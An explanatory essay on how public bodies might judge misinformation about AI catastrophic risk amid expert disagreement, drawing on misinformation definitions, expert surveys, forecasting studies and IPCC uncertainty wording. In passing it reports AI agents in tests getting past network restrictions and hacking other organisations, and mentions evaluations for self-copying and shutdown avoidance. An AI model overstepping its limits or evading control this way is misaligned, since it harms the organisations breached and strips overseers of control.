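# Who decides what counts as misinformation about AI risk when experts disagree

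## What misinformation means and what a public body can do about it

People who argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) regularly accuse one another of misleading the public. Some critics say that warnings of human extinction are misleading and serve the companies building AI. Advocates of AI safety, the field that works to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, answer that those who deny the danger are misleading the public. Governments, courts, regulators and international organisations then come under pressure to say who is wrong. On most scientific questions they would ask the experts, but experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from near zero to near certainty.

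On 17 April 2026 AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that reports on automated decision-making in Europe, published a clear version of the argument that AI companies' warnings of catastrophe serve their own interests. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compared AI executives with the tobacco executives of the 1950s, who met bad scientific news by calling for more research. On Kayser-Bril's account, AI companies instead advertise future catastrophes so that documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and only the makers of the systems seem fit to control them. The evidence is mostly about conduct. Elon Musk and other executives called in March 2023 for a moratorium on new language models, and none of them kept to it. In September, Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) interpreted the motive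 differently, arguing that insiders who warn of extinction mean that their work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment.

Johnston (2026) made the opposite charge on 25 September 2026. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston wrote that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the idea that concern about AI is a "psyop", and that they had their own reasons for wanting the public to oppose regulation. Johnston acknowledged that well-funded groups also push the warnings. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that earlier that month Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving the AI company Anthropic, had warned that AI firms were "gambling with our lives", in a post that passed 150 million views. Three weeks after Johnston's article, Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, called the stories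 of a corporate plot "clearly false", arguing in part that experts with no ties to the big companies worry just as much.

Most of this argument is about motive, which is weak evidence of whether a claim is true. A company can profit from a true warning. According to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the two companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. That may well be right, but the warnings could still be accurate, as could a rebuttal that a lobbyist pays for. A public body that wants to rule on the dispute needs a standard for judging the claim itself.

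### Three definitions and the words "at the time"

Misinformation here means a claim that is false or misleading by some stated standard, whatever the speaker intended. Disinformation is a false claim spread by someone who knows it is false. Choosing the standard is hard, and there are many candidates. The National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025), a committee report from the main US scientific academies, cites a review of health research that found 75 definitions of misinformation and related terms.

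Vraga and Bode, in *Defining Misinformation and Understanding its Bounded Nature* (2020), define misinformation as information that people consider "incorrect based on the best available evidence from relevant experts at the time". Southwell, Brennen and colleagues quote this definition in *Defining and Measuring Scientific Misinformation* (2022) and add to it. They define scientific misinformation as public information that misleads "relative to the best available scientific evidence or expertise at the time". It must also contradict people or institutions that adhere to scientific principles, and do so without offering accurate new evidence. They place scientific misinformation outside the process of scientific inquiry.

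The National Academies committee judges a claim against a body of studies more than against the views of a group of people. It defines misinformation about science as information that asserts or implies something "inconsistent with the weight of accepted scientific evidence at the time", where weight means both the quality and the quantity of the evidence. The committee left out intent, because it belongs to the speaker and is hard to establish, and also left out harm. The word "implies" covers cases like a Washington Post headline announcing that vaccinated people now made up a majority of COVID deaths. The headline was true, since the great majority of the most vulnerable people had been vaccinated, but opponents of vaccination shared it as a sign that vaccines did not work.

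These approaches are hard to apply to the claim that AI could kill everyone. Southwell and colleagues report that Vraga and Bode concede that many issues lack an expert consensus and that it can be unclear who counts as an expert. Their definition doesn't settle such cases, which is probably the right result. The definition from Southwell and colleagues has a different problem, because each side contradicts someone with scientific standing. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, finds a 10% risk of extinction "not unreasonable", while the AI researcher Gary Marcus knows of no realistic scenario for killing all humans, as The Next Web reports. The committee's approach of weighing studies avoids counting experts, but it depends on having studies, and there is no observed case of human extinction to study.

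All three definitions contain the phrase "at the time", so a verdict under any of them applies only to a particular time. The National Academies committee gives the example of COVID-19, where an early consensus that the virus spread through surfaces was replaced by a consensus that it spread through the air. Someone who insisted on airborne spread from the start could have failed the standard at first and met it later with the same claim. The committee notes that settled findings can also change, but more slowly. Awkwardly for official bodies, it adds that consensus partly reflects power, since journals, funders and guideline committees help to make it, and that dissenters with fewer resources risk being accused of spreading misinformation.

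Researchers who study misinformation do not agree on what the word means either. *A survey of expert views on misinformation* reports the answers of 150 academics, collected in the winter of 2022–23. The most popular definition, chosen by 43%, was "false and misleading information". Another 30% chose the same definition with "spread unintentionally" added. Including smaller options of that type, 40% chose a definition that excludes deliberate lies. The share was 57% among researchers who use qualitative methods and 30% among those who use quantitative ones. Yet 75% of the whole sample agreed that lies are a form of misinformation, so some respondents must have held both views.

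The experts surveyed agreed more about pseudoscience, which 85% counted as misinformation, and satire, which 77% did not. They were more divided over propaganda, which is closer to politics and which 72% of psychologists but only 36% of political scientists included. The survey warns that policymakers can exploit a vague definition to silence political opponents. That seems a fair worry for AI, where the disputed claims already bear on legislation and company valuations.

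### Four kinds of claim about AI risk

A standard of evidence works much better on some claims about AI risk than on others, so it helps to sort the claims before asking who should judge them.

A capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can or cannot do now. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into the servers of the startup Hugging Face. Investigators can check such claims against logs, but a true claim can still mislead by what it implies. Some observers noted that people had disabled some of the guardrails in these cases, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). The 2026 International AI Safety Report made a claim about what AI cannot do, finding that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose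 control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios lists access to real-world systems among the things AI would have to get much better at. The July break-ins do not overturn the report's finding, but they show how soon such a claim may need review.

A risk forecast is a statement about how likely a future harm is. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥* ("UN experts rebut AI doomsday talk"; Chen Xin, 2026), citing CBS, reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, put the chance of doomsday in 2030 at 0%. The two forecasts cover different dates, so they do not strictly contradict each other. Humanity's survival to 2036 would not easily refute Hubinger's forecast, because a 10% chance of extinction still leaves a 90% chance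 of survival. *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (New Vision, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field and co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, distinguishes what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate" from the evidence, and that experts disagree about the extrapolation.

Claims about what experts think differ from forecasts, though people often treat them as the same. The Next Web reports Coxon's assertion that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. That assertion could be true even if the developers' belief is baseless, and a survey could test it. In 2023, for example, Nirit Weiss-Blatt argued in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* that a popular claim about expert opinion was false. The claim was that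 half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. The survey behind it had gone to people who attended two conferences, and only 17% responded. Just 149 people answered one of its two extinction questions and 162 the other, and 81 gave a figure of 10% or more.

But 81 is about half of either group. The fraction was right for the people who answered, but applying it to a whole profession was a mistake. A public body could correct that mistake without taking a view on the risk of extinction.

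Value judgements concern how much risk to accept and what to give up to reduce it. Julie Steele, of OpenAI's safety team, wrote that the industry needed to slow down. Someone who shares all of Steele's factual beliefs could still disagree because they put more weight on the cures or the growth that would be lost through delay. The National Academies committee warns against using the word misinformation to obscure such differences, and gives the example of breast cancer screening, which one camp wants to start at 40 and the other at 50. The data support either recommendation, depending on whether one worries more about missed cancers or about overdiagnosis, yet the two camps have accused each other in the scientific literature of misinformation and unethical advice.

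Real statements mix these kinds of claim. Coxon's complaint that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" contains a forecast about where the research leads and a judgement about whether the stakes are acceptable, so an official who labelled it true or false would be ruling on both.

### From silence to punishment

A public body's mildest response to a disputed claim is to say nothing. This keeps it from being wrong but leaves the argument to whoever is loudest. Bengio's complaint about the debate's apocalyptic turn was that "someone else can also shout very loudly".

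A public body can also publish its own assessment. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did this on 1 July 2026, when it warned in a preliminary report that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities (United Nations, 2026). Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio's comment on the release that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. A body can describe the limits of knowledge in this way without declaring an opponent's claim false.

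To issue a correction, a public body has to pick out a particular claim, say that it is wrong and give the evidence. Emil Michael, chief technology officer of the US Defense Department, dismissed Coxon's warning as a "doom loop", but a correction would have had to identify an error in it. Some researchers doubt that corrections do enough. Seth Baum (2018) wrote about false claims on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, well before the current dispute. In *October Newsletter*, Baum emphasized stopping misinformation from spreading, because psychologists find that it is hard to dislodge once people believe it. Prevention requires someone to know early which claims are false, which may be possible for a claim about AI capabilities, but it is hard to see how anyone could do this for a ten-year forecast.

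A label goes further than a correction by putting the word "false", "misleading" or "disputed" on the claim itself, where people see it. Officials can go further still and press platforms to remove a post. This is harsher than it may sound, because a private request need not lead to a public ruling that the speaker could challenge. The last resort is a penalty, such as a fine or prosecution.

Misinformation researchers support harsher measures more than one might expect. In *A survey of expert views on misinformation*, 63% favoured removing misinformation and 53% favoured penalising people who share it on social media, compared with 89% for changes to platform design. These figures are little evidence of support for state action, because the questions concerned measures on platforms and the penalties could include a warning or reduced visibility.

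The main positions differ on who should make these choices. Some would leave them to scientific authorities, who would rule by the weight of the evidence. Others hold that no authority should rule while the experts disagree. A narrower proposal would let courts and regulators judge particular statements by companies, but not the general debate about risk. Still others would allow elected governments to call a risk claim false. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that President Trump did so when he called AI risks a "hoax".

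## How far AI experts disagree about catastrophic risk

A scientific panel, court or president that wants to call a claim about AI risk false will probably cite experts, so it matters how much the experts disagree. The best recent evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project of the Forecasting Research Institute. According to the project's founding paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), 339 experts from industry, academia and policy make forecasts every month. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasting.

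### The medians and the spread behind them

The panel's ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered catastrophic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as a disaster directly caused by AI that, within five years, kills more than a tenth of the people alive when it began. With a world population of about eight billion, that is more than 800 million deaths.

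The experts answered separately for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and the median expert gives a 0.08% chance of such a catastrophe by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid one, AI in 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, and the figures rise to 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is correct for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 figure rises about twelvefold, from a tiny base.

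So one campaigner could say that experts put the risk this century at 2%, and another could say 10%. Both would be quoting the same panel correctly but leaving out the condition their figure depends on.

In their written reasons, optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to come first and push governments to act.

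Experts do think smaller disasters are likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, compared with 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Experts also gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Multiplying the two expert medians gives a crude estimate of about a 15% chance of such an event by 2031.

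A study that MIT researchers published in June 2026 looks much more alarming. Its 272 experts, from 37 countries, judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains that the study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and see the group's answers in between. LEAP's figure for 2030 is 1% at most. But as IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes, the MIT study counted as a catastrophe more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A loss of $100 billion is far less severe than 800 million deaths, so much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from how they define "catastrophe".

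Individual experts also differ more widely than the medians show. In the panel's first results, roughly half of the total variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty. The same institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which used the same 10% threshold, gives a better idea of the spread on catastrophe itself. The median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 2%, and the median specialist at 12%. For extinction from AI, one reader calculated from the raw answers that the middle 90% of forecasts ran from less than one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered zero.

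Well-known individuals hold more extreme views. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who thinks it is effectively zero. Evan Hubinger's estimate is less extreme: he sees more than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. That is still well above the chance the median LEAP expert gives, even under rapid progress, of a tenth of humanity dying by 2050.

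### Different samples and different questions

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran the most quoted survey of AI researchers in October 2023. It followed a 2022 survey that Nirit Weiss-Blatt criticised for its small numbers, and 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues took part. The median estimate was a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives the mean as 16.2%, which is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording of the question. The title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which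 covers a later round from 2024, sums up the researchers' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

People who work on AI safety give much higher estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a private meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The lowest answer, 5%, equalled the median among the AI authors. The question did not specify AI as the cause, although most attendees plainly had AI in mind. The organisers noted that most people who attend such a meeting have already concluded that the risk deserves their attention.

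In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the answers into categories and published the results in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Only 3% of researchers named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

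| Survey | Sample | Question | Response rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | LEAP's standing panel of experts (339 at its launch) | Chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, by 2100 | Invited panel, so not comparable | Median 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields | Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Not given; only attendees who agreed to publication | Median 25%, range 5% to 95% |
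| O’Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | The one thing that worries them most about AI | 7.6% | 3% named existential risk |
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six leading venues | Chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 15% | Median 5% |

The 3% and the 5% measure different things, so both surveys can be right. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction at some point may still worry more about fraud or unemployment, which are much more likely and much closer. The London team allowed each person only one worry, so its result shows researchers' priorities. Another 4% named "alignment and control", the problem of keeping AI in line with human interests, which the team counted separately. Saying that "only 3% of AI researchers think AI could kill us" therefore misreports the survey.

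O'Donovan and colleagues have a more serious objection to surveys like the one from 2023. They argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* add that attention to speculative futures draws research and regulation away from present harms such as discrimination and the loss of privacy. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace concedes that the forecasts are probably not reliable but gives two reasons for collecting them. One is that the survey disproved the once-common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The other is that any AI policy already relies on some guess about the future, so it is better to know what well-informed people guess.

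Both surveys also have a problem with low response rates. The London team's 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The analysis included only 4,260 of the 99,516 people invited, or 4%, which is the figure AI Impacts uses when it compares the two surveys. The 15% that AI Impacts reports for its own 2023 survey is also the more generous count, but 14% of those invited reached the last question. The 2023 survey therefore got responses from a larger share of the people invited, though about 85% of them did not take part.

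The obvious suspicion is that worried researchers were keener to reply. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents and by describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". It also ran a check that I would call decisive if the numbers were less rough,

 which was to look only at people who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines before. Their median was also 5%. Highly worried people can't have produced that figure, because the check leaves them out. It remains unclear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. AI Impacts admits this, and notes that some respondents wrote in other outcomes.

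Researchers' answers can depend heavily on how a question is worded. In the same 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others when machines would be able to fully automate every occupation. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. But the researchers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, a difference of 69 years.

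Something similar happened with extinction. One random group estimated the chance that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment in any way, and its median was 5%. Another estimated the chance that this happens because humans cannot control AI, and its median was 10%. The second outcome is only one way the first could happen, so it should not be more likely, though no individual contradicted themselves because the groups contained different people.

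AI Impacts also discusses a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute that found a much larger effect. People who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5%. Others first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million. AI Impacts replies that the effect has appeared only once, and that researchers who have thought hard about the subject give numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers. This is a fair defense of the 5% median, but the result is a good reason not to make much of the difference between, say, 0.1% and 1%.

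Careful survey organisers can misread their own questions too. In its first wave, LEAP asked members to predict what share of the panel would later say that a slow, moderate or rapid scenario best matched the state of AI in 2030. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which was misleading, just as predicting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote is different from giving them a 55% chance of winning. Critics objected, and the institute corrected the text without any official ruling.

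### Who counts as an expert

Most of these surveys treat anyone who publishes on AI as an expert on its risks. Field's survey of 111 people with experience in machine learning gives some reason to doubt that assumption. It went to 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 10% replied.

Field found two clusters of belief. People in one see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that humans can switch off a system that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. People in the other see advanced AI as an agent that humans may be unable to control, and expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Overall, 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks from AI "are generally overstated", yet 77% (78% in the paper's summary) agreed that technical AI researchers should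 be concerned about them. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. People overlook this sensible position when they sort experts into believers and deniers.

The most disputed finding is about respondents' knowledge of AI safety. Field asked how well they knew concepts such as instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, like staying switched on. He found that 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

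Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the research. On this reading, these sceptics are like software developers who have never studied security, and their doubts should count for less.

But the causation could also run the other way. People who already find the danger plausible have a reason to read about it and learn its vocabulary, while those who find it silly stop early. Knowing more of the vocabulary therefore doesn't show that someone is right about the danger. Field acknowledges that people interested in safety may also have been more likely to answer the survey. About one in ten respondents worked on AI safety, and most of those had come through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was also weak, at -0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's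 answers.

If ignorance were the main cause, teaching people the arguments should change their minds. Field tried this by having respondents read a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or other technology, and opinions barely moved. They moved more when Kestin and Soares surveyed an audience at Harvard in March 2026. After Soares, who runs an institute that warns of extinction from AI, gave a talk and took questions, the median estimate of the risk among 89 attendees rose from 50% to 70%. Nine of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. That offers some support for the ignorance explanation, although people who choose to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not typical. Before the talk, however, those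 who knew the subject well gave about the same estimates as those who did not, which counts against the idea that familiarity drives concern.

Field also found that the safety researchers knew somewhat less than the others about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could say that they worry because they don't understand how the systems work. Career effects could also bias surveys, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, warns that they may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential.

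Views also differ between professions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most of its respondents expect systems resembling artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, within a very few years. The median LEAP expert expects AGI in 2050, but LEAP defines it strictly, so the gap is again partly due to different definitions.

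A public body's choice of experts partly determines the answer it gets. If it requires familiarity with safety research, it will hear mostly from people who find the danger convincing. If it relies on AI researchers in general, many of them will not have read the arguments they are judging. It could include both groups and publish their results separately, which seems most honest, but then it would have no single expert view to enforce.

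### Twenty-two forecasters try to settle it

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether experts disagree only because they rarely talk to each other for long enough. It ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptical about AI risk, and nine of those were superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned about it, and all were specialists recommended by the project's funder and people in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

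Both groups estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that keeps the world's population below a million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, but several of its members said the arguments had little to do with the change. Three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

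Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding did not explain their disagreement. Both also expected powerful AI, giving about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100.

The participants then looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, so most of the disagreement would remain in 2030.

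The two groups' more basic disagreements stayed unresolved. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as it was for large mammals on most continents when humans came. They also disagreed about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were surprisingly close. The concerned group gave a median probability of 40%, and the sceptics 30%, to a set of very bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery.

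The experts agreed more about what the numbers mean for policy. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of such disasters called for the same response. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Concern about even a small risk may help explain this result, since researchers could favour either step without thinking catastrophe is likely.

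### How good past forecasts were

One way to choose between experts is to check how accurate their past forecasts were. This is partly possible for the 2022 tournament, in which 169 people took part. The Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 of its questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and specialists had done about equally well. Both groups had clearly beaten educated members of the public but had underestimated progress in AI.

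AI also came close to meeting a more recent forecast more than seven months before its deadline. In April and May 2026, LEAP's experts predicted the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, compared with a record of 1.5 hours at the time. On 8 May, before the forecasting round had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

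In 2025, experts surveyed by LEAP estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of hard mathematical questions with a million-dollar reward for each. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Estimates for 2040 varied widely, with a quarter of the experts giving 81% or more and another quarter giving 30% or less. In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, was proved with the help of AI.

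One surprise proves little, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. But together with the tournament's result, it suggests that experts as a group have underestimated the pace of AI progress. If so, LEAP's forecasts for rapid progress deserve more weight than its forecasts for slow progress, and the relevant median for 2100 is closer to 10% than to 2%.

Forecasters have no track record on whether rapid AI progress would kill people on a catastrophic scale. The superforecasters and specialists who made forecasts in 2022 have been about equally accurate on the questions settled so far, but their median probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of almost six. Their past accuracy therefore gives an official no reason to prefer either estimate.

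## The view that scientific authorities should decide by the weight of evidence

Many researchers who study misinformation would let scientific bodies judge technical claims, even on a subject where experts disagree as widely as they do about AI. Most people cannot check such claims themselves. A voter who hears that an AI agent broke out of its test environment cannot read the logs and has to trust someone else's account, and the people most eager to give one often have a financial stake in the matter.

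The National Academies committee gathered examples of this from other industries. In the 1960s and 1970s, the sugar industry funded influential research to shift the blame for heart disease from sugar to fat. The drug company Purdue Pharma relied on a selected set of small studies to promote its opioid OxyContin as safe and not addictive. Both could cite real papers, so a doctor who checked the citations would have needed to know the rest of the literature to see the problem.

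The committee would judge a claim against all of the evidence together. The National Academies define false science information as "a mischaracterization of the 'weight' of evidence as found in ...". Under this standard, a well-designed randomised trial of hormone replacement therapy can outweigh a larger number of observational studies. By the same reasoning, one careful independent test of an AI model could outweigh a dozen favourable tests designed by its developer.

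In *Liars know they are lying*, Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues (2024) defended misinformation research against critics who think misinformation is too hard to identify for the research to be useful. They argued that researchers can often identify deliberate falsehoods, for example by comparing a company's public statements with its internal documents. They also pointed to remedies that involve no censorship. This is a good argument about lies, but it applies to fewer of the claims in the AI dispute than its supporters might hope. The paper distinguishes disinformation from good-faith disagreement, and as far as anyone can tell, Evan Hubinger's forecast of extinction is sincere.

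### What its supporters concede

The National Academies committee concedes that "definitive truth assessments may be difficult to make" for some claims. It notes that "vaccines are safe" is less misleading than "vaccines are dangerous", but that neither is precisely correct, because widely used vaccines are generally safe and some of them pose dangers to some people. Rating claims one by one is also expensive, and many studies of health misinformation needed people with medical degrees or doctorates to do it.

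In *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Misinformation?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, committee member Asheley Landrum narrowed the definition further to information "for which there is an evidence base", even a small one. Landrum distinguished this from questions about whether somebody holds an opinion or which policy is best. A ten-year forecast of extinction is at best a borderline case under that definition.

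The committee also discusses the burden of proof, which matters a lot for AI, using an example from medicine. Doctors presume that a new drug does not work and may be risky until evidence shows otherwise, so a person who calls an untested drug safe is making the unsupported claim. If officials presumed the same about new AI models, a company that called its model safe would have to produce the evidence, whereas if they presumed that new software is harmless, the burden would fall on whoever gave the warning. When there is little evidence to weigh, this presumption largely determines the verdict, and officials cannot determine from any study which presumption to adopt.

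### Assessing the evidence without labelling anyone

A scientific authority can assess evidence without labelling claims as misinformation. The United Nations University (2025) describes science-policy interfaces, institutions that gather the research on a subject for governments but do not tell them what to do. It argues that "the separation of assessment from regulatory functions preserves scientific credibility".

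The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments help choose its questions, review its drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers. The experts assess the evidence and write the reports. A minister, journalist or judge can then compare a particular claim with the published finding. If the science changes, the experts revise the finding in the next report, and nobody has had a post removed or been fined because of the old one.

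A standing panel can also assess the evidence before rumours spread. Landrum describes "information voids", subjects on which people are looking for answers but no reliable ones exist yet. Rumours filled such a void at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. If a panel has already published its assessment, reporters can consult it on the day a claim appears, whereas a correction arrives after the claim has spread. The weakness is that no scientific assessment will reach as many people as Jacob Coxon's post about AI companies did.

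### How the climate panel words its uncertainty

For this to work, readers need to know what "likely" and "confident" mean. Mastrandrea and colleagues set out the IPCC's method in a 2010 guidance note for those writing its fifth assessment report.

Assessors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate the agreement as low, medium or high. From these two ratings they choose a level of confidence on a five-step scale from very low to very high. Confidence rises with more evidence and more agreement, but there is no formula for choosing the level, so assessors have to use judgement and explain it.

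Confidence describes how well founded a finding is, not how probable an outcome is. A finding includes a likelihood word only if that probability can be quantified from statistics, models or expert judgement. Each word stands for a fixed range of probabilities.

| Likelihood word | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
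| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely". Authors should pick the narrower term if the evidence supports it. When authors give a likelihood without a confidence level, readers can assume that confidence is high or very high.

One instruction in the note is especially useful for AI. If scientists poorly understand the processes behind an outcome, or cannot measure them, a report should not assign a confidence level. It should describe the evidence and how much scientists agree, and explain what the outcome depends on.

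Consider a claim of the kind that circulated in the autumn of 2026: "AI agents have started escaping, and they could wipe us out within ten years." Written in the climate panel's form, it comes apart into three statements:

> Between May and July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI got past network restrictions and compromised parts of two companies' systems, with no human directing the individual steps (robust evidence, high agreement, very high confidence). They did so because their training gave them goals that conflict with their developers' intentions (medium evidence, medium agreement, medium confidence). More capable agents could cause human extinction within ten years (limited evidence, low agreement, no confidence level or likelihood assigned).

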